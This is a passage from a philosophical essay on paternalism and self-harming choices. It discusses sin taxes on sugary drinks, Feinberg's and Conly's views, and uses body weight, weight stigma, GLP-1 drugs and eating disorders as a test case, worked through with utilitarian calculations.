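The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected to Parfit in 1989 that people must regard themselves as one agent over time to act at all. Someone who trains as a doctor or raises a child is carrying out a plan that makes sense only if the person who finishes it is the one who started. This is a good reply for Tom, who has a career and plans for his retirement, but it is weaker for the boy, who may have no plans beyond the summer.

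Parfit's argument seems strongest in theory when a person's later self least resembles the present one, but it then has the least practical force, because the later self's values are hardest to predict. Nearly everyone would object to lung cancer, but a man of 70 might be glad that he spent his twenties climbing mountains, even with a ruined knee. The argument therefore works best for severe harms that almost any later self would reject, and those are the only cases in which Parfit thought imprudence gravely wrong.

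Rasmusen (2012) instead treats one person as three selves at different times and assumes that the person can't borrow against future income. Discouraging a vice can then leave every self better off if the later self compensates the earlier one. In the treat example, the present self gives up 8 units and the later self avoids a loss of 10. If the later self could pass 9 units back, each would gain 1. This answers the complaint that prudence sacrifices the younger self to the older one, but only if someone arranges the transfer, because a ban without compensation leaves the present self 8 units worse off.

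### Wants shaped by poor options

Goodin applies the term "adaptive preferences" mainly to people who change their minds to excuse their own weakness. The term more often refers to people who stop wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable in which a fox decides that the grapes out of its reach must be sour. Similarly, a woman who grew up without a school nearby may sincerely say that she has no interest in reading.

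Asking the woman again won't reveal much. Anna could learn more by looking at women from the same village who had the chance to learn to read, or by offering her lessons and seeing whether she continues. That evidence is imperfect, because people who learn to read may adapt to their new lives just as they did to their old ones, but those who have tried both can at least compare the two.

This supports adding options, since taking one away usually makes a bad situation worse. A man with little money might be able to spend his evenings either drinking, which is worth 4 units to him after counting the harm, or watching television, which is worth 3. Banning drink would make him 1 unit worse off. A free evening class worth 6 units would make him 2 units better off, and he could ignore it if the organisers had misjudged his tastes.

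### Putting a price on the mistake

Economists use the term "internality" for harm that people do to their later selves and fail to count when choosing. The man with the treat faces a later harm of 10 and counts only 7 of it, so his internality is 3. If a tax on the treat took 3 units from him on the day, the treat would be worth 8 − 3 = 5 to him, less than the 7 he counts, and he would go without.

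Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) point out in *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?* that an internality is only the part of the harm to health that people mistakenly fail to take into account.

To measure that part, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, surveyed 18,000 American households whose grocery purchases were already on record. The survey tested people's knowledge of nutrition and asked about their self-control. The calculation then had three stages:

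1. They compared the purchases of households with different scores, adjusting for demographics and what people said about their tastes.
2. From this comparison, they predicted what each household would buy with perfect self-control and a dietitian's knowledge. The answer was 31% to 37% fewer sugary drinks.
3. They worked out how large a price rise would cut purchases by the same amount. This gave an average internality of about 0.93 cents per ounce.

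Adding 0.85 cents per ounce for costs to other people, mainly through health insurance, gives 1.78 cents. That would be the right tax if a dollar mattered equally to everyone. But poor households buy more sugary drinks, so they would pay more of the tax. They also seem to make larger mistakes, so they would gain more from cutting down. With both effects included, the main estimate of the best national tax is 1.42 cents per ounce, or 39% of the average price. Most other plausible assumptions give between 1 and 2.1 cents. A city might want a tax as low as 0.53 cents, because its residents can shop elsewhere.

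Allcott and colleagues say that the first stage is the weakest. People with poor self-control may also like sugary drinks more, in ways that their answers don't capture, and the method would then treat part of their taste as a mistake. I also worry about the survey question, which asked whether people drank sugary drinks more often than they "should". Someone who answers yes may be reporting a considered preference, or may have absorbed other people's disapproval.

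Kalamov estimates the internality without survey questions, by comparing the observed change in demand for sugary drinks with the change expected of a rational consumer when health insurance improves. Better insurance reduces what illness will cost a drinker, which should increase demand, while higher premiums leave less money to spend on the drinks. The resulting estimate is 1.08 to 1.32 cents per ounce, fairly close to the earlier figure.

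In the experiment on drink labels, Allcott and colleagues put the average internality at $2.56 per 12-pack, or about 1.8 cents per ounce. That isn't independent confirmation, because they used the same method as in 2019 to turn survey answers into money.

These studies make a reasonable case that many people drink more sugar than they would choose to on reflection. But they all assume that the patient, informed judgement is the correct one, which Bernheim and Rangel warn against. The studies' agreement on a tax of about a cent or two per ounce doesn't show that this assumption is right.

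### From soft paternalism to bans

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg defended soft paternalism, which leaves voluntary choices alone. He thought dangerous and irreversible choices should have to meet a higher standard of voluntariness, and that outsiders could intervene briefly to find out whether a choice met it. On this view, someone could stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge long enough to ask whether he knew it was unsafe.

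Conly argues that voluntary choices can't be clearly separated from involuntary ones, because being informed and being rational are both matters of degree. On her account, even Feinberg has to call many acts involuntary that people willingly performed but hadn't thought through clearly. She would instead weigh the benefits of each restriction against its drawbacks, and would ban cigarettes, limit restaurant portions, require people to save more and control how much they can borrow. She argues that education and high prices haven't reduced smoking enough, since about 20% of American adults still smoked when she wrote.

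She wants laws to help people reach their own goals, not to impose better values on them, and she would count resentment and loss of privacy against those laws. Where possible, she would stop companies from making cigarettes rather than punish smokers. A utilitarian should agree with much of this, and it challenges deference to people's own judgement more seriously than a simple dislike of their habits does.

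Her argument about lines is less convincing. There is no exact moment when day becomes night, but midnight is still dark. She also says that if a tax makes cigarettes too expensive for smokers to afford, it has the same effect as a ban. That is true of a very high tax but not of a moderate one, as a second customer for the treat shows:

| Buyer | Pleasure today | Later cost | Later cost as the buyer counts it | Real effect of buying |
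|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | 8 | 10 | 7 | −2 |
| Enthusiast | 13 | 10 | 10 | +3 |

A ban leaves the first buyer 2 units better off and the enthusiast 3 units worse off, a net loss of 1. A tax worth 2 units on the day stops the first buyer, because 6 is less than 7, but the enthusiast still buys, because 11 is more than 10. The enthusiast pays 2 units in tax, which the government can spend on something useful. With different numbers the ban could be better, particularly if almost every buyer regretted the purchase, as Conly believes most smokers do.

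*Behavioral Welfare Economics* proposes a position between Feinberg's and Conly's. Regulators should start from a presumption in favour of people's self-regarding choices if those choices are well informed and sufficiently free from bias. They could still set the presumption aside if people were getting far too little in return for, say, an early death.

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman object that planners don't know enough to apply any of these positions. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), they argue that a planner would have to know people's true preferences, how strong each bias is, how biases interact, and how all of this varies from person to person. The planner would also have to know what people already do to control themselves. If the present-biased buyer has promised to put 2 units' worth of money in a charity box whenever he has the treat, he already goes without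 it, and a tax designed for his bias corrects a mistake he no longer makes.

The objection affects Feinberg less than Conly, because asking a man whether he knows about the bridge takes very little knowledge. But if officials treated every bias psychologists discover as a reason to call a choice involuntary, Feinberg's view would become vulnerable too, because they would need most of the information Conly's planner needs.

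Conly partly accepts that outsiders know too little to choose for other people. She rejects arranged marriages and state-assigned careers because nobody knows enough about which couples will be happy or who has talent. She thinks health is different, since nobody wants to be ill. But people who agree about illness can still disagree about how much pleasure to give up to avoid it, and on that question a planner knows little more about a given person than a matchmaker does. Her best reply is that legislators only need to know enough to do more good than harm. They may well know enough about cigarettes, since so many smokers have tried to stop.

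### Whether officials avoid the same errors

Goodin believes public officials can make better decisions than individuals in the cases on his list. Officials have no personal stake in other people's choices, so the psychological forces that mislead the chooser don't affect them. He gives a reason for each kind of error, though some are better than others.

The case for letting outsiders judge is strongest when a choice involves probabilities. A smoker can tell himself that he will be one of the lucky ones, but an official responsible for a million smokers knows that many of them won't be. Officials can still misjudge risks that have just been in the news, especially when voters are frightened.

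Goodin also says that officials have no need to save face when somebody else's willpower fails. That is true when a smoker fails to quit, but officials do have to explain the failures of their own policies. A minister who has spent five years promoting a campaign against drinking has a strong motive to believe that it works. If it doesn't, more people will suffer from the minister's mistake than from one smoker's excuses.

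Goodin argues that officials take a longer view of the future because institutions outlive the people in them. But ministers usually face an election within a few years, and Goodin himself relies on elections to keep them honest. If voters are too short-sighted to judge their own interests, it is hard to see why they would reward a government for looking thirty years ahead. Goodin answers in a footnote that people take a longer view as voters than in private life, supporting public works whose benefits will come only after they are dead. If he is right, a vote for a sugar tax could be a form of self-restraint like Tom's arrangement with the wine, though a majority that votes for the tax also restrains people who never asked for help.

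Conly similarly argues that lawmakers can be more objective because they aren't the ones facing the temptation. Distance removes one source of error, but it also removes information. An official who isn't hungry isn't tempted by someone else's dinner, just as the planner wasn't tempted by the birthday meal, and may undervalue the dinner as a result. Having no stake doesn't make outsiders neutral either. Those in the Cologne experiment gained nothing from the choosers' decisions and still imposed their own standards of patience.

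Rizzo and Whitman add in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that people have stronger incentives to correct their private mistakes than their political ones. If Tom's evenings make him miserable, he will feel it and can change them the next day, but an official who mistakenly makes a million evenings a little duller may never find out.

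## Body weight and weight loss as a test case

In an online discussion about how to raise an unhealthy habit with a partner, one participant used ice cream as the example and suggested that overweight people with understanding partners might stop overindulging without being asked. A second objected that this made being fat sound like a nasty thing to do to the people around you, and asked whether the first also avoided befriending motorcyclists. The first replied that they wouldn't tell anyone how to act, but that it hurt to watch people harm themselves. A third pointed out that people eat ice cream because it also gives them pleasure and company, and thought it was up to the eater to weigh these against the harm.

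The sadness may be sincere, but it gives the eater little reason to stop, just as Tom's mother's worry doesn't oblige him to give up wine. The third participant has a better argument, though it combines the principle that people are the best judges of their own interests with a right to decide even when they judge badly.

The first participant also slipped from discussing what people eat to discussing what they weigh. Most critics of other people's weight do the same, because they can see people's bodies but not the choices that led to them.

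### Weight and the choices behind it

Doctors usually classify weight by body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. They call people with a BMI of 30 or more obese. They can't tell from BMI alone what caused a person's weight. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan (2013), in *Obesity*, lists causes including age, genes, illness, poverty, long commutes and large restaurant portions.

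Twin studies usually attribute between 40% and 70% of the differences in BMI within a population to genetic differences. Weight can still change. The philosopher Rekha Nath writes in *Fat Acceptance* (2025) that about 42% of American adults are now obese, nearly three times the share in the 1970s, and genes can't have changed that fast. More plausibly, some people inherit bodies that gain weight easily when food is cheap and most jobs involve sitting down. Others stay thin in the same surroundings without trying, so a thin person who credits self-control may be thin because of their genes instead.

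Losing weight is also much harder than deciding to. Nath reports that more than 90% of dieters fail to lose much weight and keep it off, whichever diet they follow. Most lose weight for a few months, reach a plateau, and regain most of it over the next few years. Callahan disagrees with Nath about what to do but agrees that the success rate is very low. Nath adds that dieters end up heavier on average than people who started at a similar weight and didn't diet. This may be partly because people who are already gaining weight have more reason to diet.

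GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide, reduce appetite and have improved the odds of losing weight. In *An experimental investigation of the stigmatization of weight loss and regain*, Standen, Phelan and Tomiyama (2026) describe the drugs as effective but say that people tend to regain a substantial amount of weight within a year of stopping. The writer Noah Smith is more optimistic in Noahpinion's *It's OK not to be fat*, reporting that most users keep the weight off after stopping and fewer than one in five regain it all.

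Standen and colleagues have the better evidence. They cite trials in which everyone first took the drug and some were then randomly assigned to switch to a placebo. People who choose to stop may differ from those who continue, and some may start again or change to another drug.

Whether someone should try to lose weight, even for their own sake, therefore depends on their chance of success. Take Leila, a teacher in her forties who has dieted several times. Lasting weight loss would be worth 50 units of well-being to her, and each attempt costs her 6 in effort and disappointment. If another diet has a 10% chance of lasting success, it is worth 0.1 × 50 − 6 = −1. A treatment with the same cost and a 40% chance is worth 0.4 × 50 − 6 = +14. She could refuse the diet and accept the treatment without changing her mind about food, health or how she wants to look. A critic who complained that she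 had done nothing about her weight for years would have missed that she was judging correctly. (The people in Levitt's coin-toss experiment who started a diet were happier after two months, but not detectably so after six.)

### Who pays for other people's weight

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer denies that weight is self-regarding. In a column reprinted in The Moscow Times as *Fat People Should Pay More* (2012), he describes a slight woman at an airport who pays extra for about 40 kilograms of luggage. A man who must weigh at least 40 kilograms more than she does pays nothing extra, although the plane burns as much fuel to carry a kilogram of body weight as a kilogram of luggage.

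Singer takes his figures from a former chief economist of the airline Qantas. The average adult passenger had become 2 kilograms heavier since 2000, which added $472 to the fuel bill for a large aircraft flying from Sydney to London. The economist proposed a surcharge of $29 on a return ticket for a passenger 25 kilograms above a standard weight, and a discount for a light passenger.

Singer says the surcharge would recover a cost and not punish a sin, so it is a poor basis for criticising anyone. A tall rower would pay as much as a shorter, fatter man of the same weight. Once both had paid, neither would be imposing fuel costs on other passengers. By Mill's sorting test, refusing to pay the surcharge would break an obligation, but being heavy would not.

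A utilitarian also has to ask what the surcharge would achieve. Moving $29 from heavier passengers to lighter ones saves no fuel unless it leads people to pack less, fly less or lose weight, and $29 is a small part of the fare to the other side of the world. Some passengers would dread being weighed, though Singer suggests weighing people together with their luggage to spare them embarrassment. *Pay-by-weight airfares are an ethical minefield* (2024) describes how Samoa Air, which has since closed, charged by the combined weight of passenger and luggage. Canada, by contrast, forbids airlines to charge for a second seat that a passenger needs because of a disability, including a functional disability due to obesity.

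Medical costs are far larger than fuel costs. Singer cites an estimate that overweight and obese people accounted for an extra $127 billion of health spending in the United States and Canada. *Challenging Anti-Fatness Amid the Climate Crisis*, which criticises arguments like his, cites a later official American estimate that put the cost of obesity at about $173 billion.

Comparing the medical bills of heavier and lighter people can mislead, because illness sometimes causes weight gain and poverty can contribute to both. The economists John Cawley and Chad Meyerhoefer (2012) used the weight of a biological relative to isolate the genetic part of a person's weight. They estimated that obesity raised a person's medical costs by $2,741 a year in 2005 prices, about four times the estimate from a simple comparison.

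These estimates don't show who pays. In *Who Pays for Obesity?* (2011), Jay Bhattacharya and Neeraj Sood argue that obese American workers with insurance through their employer bear much of the cost themselves through lower wages. Where insurance does spread the cost, this makes society poorer only if it leads people to gain weight. Suppose Leila and nine others share an insurance pool, and her care costs $1,000 more than anyone else's. Each member pays $100 of the extra cost, so the other nine pay $900 in total. If Leila would weigh the same whoever paid, pooling transfers that $900 but doesn't increase the amount of medical care used.

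A utilitarian still counts the $1,000 of care as a cost, and has a reason to favour cheap ways of preventing the illness. But the cost gives the other nine little grievance against Leila. They joined the pool because any of them might have been the one who needed expensive care.

Annual costs also leave out how long people live. Callahan cites research by Pieter van Baal and colleagues (2008), who modelled Dutch medical costs over whole lifetimes. From the age of 20, obese people cost about €250,000 each and healthy people of normal weight who didn't smoke about €281,000, because the second group lived longer and had more of the illnesses of old age. For a utilitarian, the lost years of life far outweigh the €31,000 saved. But most of that loss falls on the person who makes the choices, so the case looks more like Tom's than like Singer's airport.

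If shared medical costs make it other people's business when Leila stays heavy, the same is true when she takes drugs to lose weight. Standen and colleagues put the American list price of GLP-1 drugs at about $1,200 a month, or about $700 after manufacturers' discounts. At the lower price, a year's supply costs $8,400, well above Cawley and Meyerhoefer's estimate of the annual medical cost of obesity, even allowing for inflation. Cheaper drugs or large enough later savings could reverse that comparison. Anyone who cites insurance premiums to criticise people for being fat cannot consistently ignore premiums when judging people who take the drugs, or the other way round.

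A person's weight might also affect others by example. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler (2007) studied a network of about 12,000 people over 32 years and found that a person's chance of becoming obese rose by 57% if a friend became obese. This could be partly because people tend to choose friends who resemble them, and friends often live near the same restaurants. Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher (2008) showed that similar methods made acne, headaches and even height appear to spread between friends. Some of the influence may be real, but a friend who starts ordering dessert because Leila does is still making her own choice, like the colleagues who copied Tom.

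Singer proposes taxing the foods that contribute most to obesity and using the revenue to offset the costs, a more modest conclusion than his headline suggests. Like the soda tax, this requires a judgement about products and prices, but nobody has to disapprove of anyone's body.

### Callahan's case for social pressure

Callahan believes that disapproval is what's missing. When he smoked, people criticised him, taxed his cigarettes and sent him outside, and he says the shame did as much to make him stop as the threat to his health. He wanted a milder version for weight, "stigmatization lite", that would lead people to ask themselves, for example, whether they are pleased with how they look and whether they know that many people look down on those who are very overweight. The last question is meant to warn them of what lies ahead if they do nothing.

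Callahan had seen decades of education and treatment achieve very little. His claim that no technology had made a major difference is now out of date, because he wrote in 2013, when the available drugs didn't help much. The pressure was mainly meant for people who weren't overweight yet, and he conceded that it wouldn't help most people who already were.

This is a serious problem for a utilitarian defence of Callahan's plan, because the people who would suffer most from the stigma are those he expects it not to help. By his figures, 67 in every 100 Americans were overweight or obese. If extra stigma lowered each one's well-being by just 1 unit, and preventing one of the other 33 from gaining weight were worth 20 units, the campaign would have to succeed with at least 4 of the 33, or about one in eight, to do more good than harm. He offers no evidence that it would work so well.

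The comparison with smoking is also weaker than it looks. A smoker who quits escapes the disapproval. If Leila starts walking to work and eating more vegetables, she may be healthier within months but look the same, so strangers will still disapprove of her. They won't disapprove of a thin man who never exercises. Tomiyama and Mann (2013), in *If Shaming Reduced Obesity, There Would Be No Fat People*, cite research reviews in which obese people who were physically active had a lower risk of death than sedentary people of normal weight.

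Tomiyama and Mann's main reply is that heavier people already meet with contempt from early childhood, at work and in hospital, and yet obesity had not declined. Callahan thought many people failed to notice their own weight, so Tomiyama and Mann put his questions to 258 people, most of them overweight or obese. Of these, 91% already knew that many people look down on the very overweight, and 88% were not pleased with how they looked. Most of them would have learned nothing new from the questions and would have been hurt by them.

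They also ran an experiment in which 372 people answered either Callahan's questions or neutral questions about the environment, then chose what they would like to eat at that moment from an array of foods. Those who answered Callahan's questions picked an average of 2.24 sugary foods, compared with 0.95 in the other group, and their choices contained 23% more calories. This small study of a single choice can't show how months of pressure would affect anyone's weight. But it is direct evidence against Callahan's own wording, which was meant to have the opposite effect.

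Another reply in the same issue, *Obesity Stigma*, questions whether shame was responsible for the decline in smoking, since taxes and other measures aimed at everyone seem to have caused most of it. It adds that using stigma would be unjust even if it did reduce obesity. A utilitarian can't accept that last point as it stands, but can count the damage stigma does to people's lives as a harm that any benefit would have to outweigh.

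### Discrimination and later weight gain

Longer studies rely on people's own reports of discrimination. *Perceived Weight Discrimination and Obesity* (Sutin and Terracciano, 2013) used data on 6,157 Americans aged 50 and over, collected in 2006 and 2010. About 8% reported discrimination because of their weight. Among people who weren't obese in 2006, those who reported it had 2.54 times the odds of being obese four years later as those who didn't.

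Much of that difference could exist even if discrimination had no effect. People just below the threshold for obesity are more likely both to attract comments about their weight and to cross the threshold later. When the researchers adjusted for starting BMI, the odds ratio fell to 1.72 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.95). At that ratio, if 8 in 100 people who reported no weight discrimination became obese, about 13 in 100 of those who reported it would.

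People who report weight discrimination differ in other ways too. *The role of stress and health behaviour* describes an English sample in which 27% of them were in the poorest fifth by wealth, compared with 15% of everyone else. Sutin and Terracciano adjusted for education but not for wealth. Some participants may also have reported discrimination because they were already putting on weight.

However, discrimination over race or sex did not predict obesity, so the result isn't just a sign that unhappy or mistreated people gain weight. Data on older adults in England also link weight discrimination to later weight gain, even after adjustment for wealth. But people who were already obese were no more likely to remain so if they reported discrimination.

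Discrimination could plausibly cause weight gain, for instance by discouraging exercise. *Association between perceived weight discrimination and physical activity* (Jackson and Steptoe, 2017) found that people who reported weight discrimination had about 60% higher odds of being inactive than others of similar BMI. In National Geographic's *Weight-shaming frequently backfires. Why do doctors and families do it?*, the psychologist Janet Tomiyama suggests that this is because people who have been mocked for their size don't want to put on tight clothes and go to the gym.

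Critics who say they shame people about their weight for their own good bear the burden of proof, because the hurt they cause is fairly certain and there is no good evidence of the benefit. This holds even though the evidence does not prove that shaming makes people fatter.

### Accepting fatness and wanting to be thinner

Nath concludes that society should stop treating fatness as a failure. She uses "fat" as a neutral description and asks her audience to imagine people paying no more attention to body size than to the shape of earlobes. Fat acceptance, as she describes it, calls for an end to bullying and discrimination at work, and for medical care that aims to improve health at any size instead of reaching a target weight. Nearly all of this concerns how people treat each other, so a utilitarian can support it without deciding whether being fat is bad for anyone.

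The patient advocate Ragen Chastain argues in Scientific American's *The Impact of Weight Stigma on Health* that much of the ill health blamed on weight may come from stigma, repeated dieting and worse medical care. Jackson, Beeken and Wardle (2015) offer some support for this in the case of happiness. In *Obesity, perceived weight discrimination, and psychological well‐being in older adults in England*, they found that weight discrimination statistically accounted for part of the link between obesity and lower life satisfaction. Someone who compared the happiness of fat and thin people would therefore attribute to weight some of the harm that other people cause.

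But stigma is unlikely to explain everything. Chastain discusses a trial in which semaglutide reduced major heart problems by 20% in relative terms. Randomisation should have made past stigma about equal in both groups, so stigma can't easily explain the difference, though the drug may protect the heart in ways unrelated to weight. Chastain objects that the absolute reduction was only 1.5 percentage points, or 15 fewer cases per 1,000 people. That is a good reason to give patients both figures. People's own preferences should count most in deciding whether a reduction of that size is worth the side effects.

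Smith argues that it is fine to want to be thinner. He thinks that shaming fat people is pointless, but that fat acceptance is bad for society because obesity is very unhealthy. He suggests treating weight as a technological problem. People who have a washing machine don't see washing clothes by hand as a test of character, and he sees no reason to think differently about a drug that saves them from monitoring every meal.

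Some people want to be thinner mainly because others treat thin people better, and Chastain warns against changing ourselves to suit those who mistreat us. For one person, though, the better treatment may be a real gain. Suppose a drug would give Leila 5 units of better health and 5 units of better treatment by other people, while its side effects and expense would take away 7. Taking it would leave her 3 units better off. If people stopped treating heavier people worse, she would get the better treatment without the drug, and taking it would leave her 2 units worse off. She judges her own interests correctly in both situations. The people who treat her worse because of her weight are harming someone other than themselves.

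### Blamed for losing weight

Leila may not get the better treatment she expects. Standen and colleagues asked 607 Americans to read about a fictional 38-year-old with a long history of obesity and rate the person on scales from 1 to 7. The descriptions differed only in what they said about weight loss:

| Description | Willingness to spend time with the person | Negative traits, such as laziness |
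|---|---|---|
| Lost weight through diet and exercise | 5.51 | 2.18 |
| No weight loss mentioned | 5.25 | 2.45 |
| Lost weight with a GLP-1 drug | 4.99 | 2.63 |

Participants were least willing to spend time with the person who had used a drug, though the researchers had expected them to be harshest towards the one who hadn't lost weight. On negative traits, the difference between those two was not statistically significant. In a second experiment with 706 people, participants judged someone who had regained weight after stopping a drug about as harshly as someone who had regained it after a diet.

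The differences are modest, and every average in the first column is on the friendly side of the scale. Standen and colleagues also point out that we rarely know how a stranger lost weight unless they tell us. So the obvious way to avoid the penalty is to keep quiet, but friends who hide a prescription can't ask each other about side effects.

People who disapprove of the drugs often call them cheating or the easy way out. But Leila isn't competing with anyone, and nobody else loses anything when she finds it easier to eat less. A more careful objection is that the drugs bypass self-control and resilience, which people need in order to run their own lives. Ryan and Savulescu examine this "argument from virtue" in connection with children and reject it in *The ethics of Wegovy* (2025). For a utilitarian, self-control is valuable for its effects. Leila might use the attention she saves on her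 students, or she might have got more lasting benefit from learning to enjoy exercise. Which is true depends on the person, and disapproving of shortcuts doesn't help anyone find out.

In an earlier paper, *The Ethics of Ozempic and Wegovy* (2025), the same two philosophers conclude that many concerns about semaglutide are legitimate but give no conclusive reason against prescribing it for weight loss. Räsänen and Ahola-Launonen (2025), in *Weighty matters*, reply that this pays too little attention to inequality, and that presenting drugs as the solution makes dealing with the social causes of ill health seem less urgent. They may be right about governments. But Leila wouldn't make fresh food cheaper by refusing a prescription, so their objection is no reason to criticise her for accepting one.

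### A relative's remark and a doctor's advice

The formula for speaking up gives very different results for two conversations about Leila's weight. As before, *m* is the chance of a mistake (here, not seeking treatment), *c* the chance of correcting it, *d* the chance of talking her out of a sound decision, and *h* the hurt. Correcting a mistake is worth 50 units, and pushing her into an attempt she was right to avoid does 10 units of harm.

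At a family lunch, Leila's uncle watches her take some ice cream and says that she of all people should leave it. He has even odds of being right that she should do something about her weight. But she has heard such remarks since she was a child, so *c* is only 1%. There is a 5% chance that he shames her into another hopeless diet, and the remark hurts by 2 units in front of her family:

0.5 × 0.01 × 50 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 10 − 2 = 0.25 − 0.25 − 2 = −2

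Even if he were certain, with *m* at 1, the total would be 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. To break even, he would also need at least a 4% chance of changing her mind, and his remarks haven't worked in forty years.

A month later, Leila asks her doctor whether treatment would be worthwhile. The doctor has her blood tests and can tell her how likely she is to benefit, what the side effects are and what usually happens when people stop. This time *c* is 30%, *d* is 10% and *h* is 0.5:

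0.5 × 0.3 × 50 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 7.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +6.5

The doctor's suspicion could still spoil the conversation. Some English doctors interviewed for *GPs’ perspectives on GLP-1RAs for obesity management* worried that patients who asked for the drugs wanted a "quick fix" so they could go on living as before. If Leila notices that suspicion, she will find the question more painful to ask and trust the answer less.

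The calculation changes again if Leila comes in with a sore wrist and the doctor starts talking about her weight. If *c* and *d* are both 5% and *h* is 2, the total is 1.25 − 0.25 − 2 = −1. Nath says that heavier people are more likely to put off check-ups and cancer screening, and Chastain describes doctors so preoccupied with a patient's weight that they stop listening to the complaint. If the lecture creates a 10% chance that Leila will avoid appointments worth 40 units to her, the total falls to −5. A doctor with good medical reasons to raise the subject could treat the wrist first and then ask whether she would like to talk about her weight, which would do very little harm if she said no.

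### Eating disorders

Leila can weigh ice cream against her health about as well as most people can. A person with an eating disorder may be unable to, because the illness affects the judgement others would defer to. Someone with anorexia may understand every fact about the danger and reason well about work or money, yet make every decision about food out of an intense fear of gaining weight.

In the earlier model of disagreement, if a woman is right only 10% of the time about whether she is eating enough, and a friend is right 70% of the time, the friend will be right in about 95% of their disagreements, assuming their mistakes are independent. She might still be right 90% of the time about everything else, and her friend would have no reason to overrule her there.

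Outsiders can't recognise anorexia from someone's weight. Nath cites estimates that it affects two to three times as many people at or above a "normal" weight as underweight people. Larger patients suffer nearly all the same damage, including heart problems and a higher risk of death, but they are much less likely to get treatment. Friends and even doctors may congratulate them on losing weight. Anna's idea of telling Tom how well he looks after a fortnight without wine was harmless, but the same compliment can make an eating disorder worse.

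Talk about weight can also affect people who hear it. According to *Beyond Weight Loss*, a review of GLP-1 drugs and eating disorders, stories about losing weight through diet and exercise sometimes led observers to report more harmful thoughts about their own eating. So even people who are pleased with their weight loss have a reason to be careful about where they discuss it.

When Leila asked about a drug, the doctor could take her wish to lose weight as evidence of what would be good for her. In someone with an eating disorder, the same wish may be a symptom, so a doctor should check for an eating disorder before prescribing anything that reduces appetite.

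None of this entitles people to diagnose everyone whose eating they dislike. Someone worried about a friend needs only enough evidence to justify suggesting that she see a doctor or contact an eating-disorder service, and can offer to go with her. Mentioning that she seems frightened or exhausted is better than commenting on her body or what she eats. Fainting or heart symptoms call for urgent medical help, even if she insists that she is fine. Blaming her is useless, because she is already ashamed and can't just decide to be well.

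If her life is in danger and the illness has left her unable to weigh the decision, even a soft paternalist can support treating her against her stated wishes. Her judgement of what is good for her becomes more reliable as she recovers. She can then say what she wants her family and doctors to do if the illness returns, including which of her refusals they should ignore.
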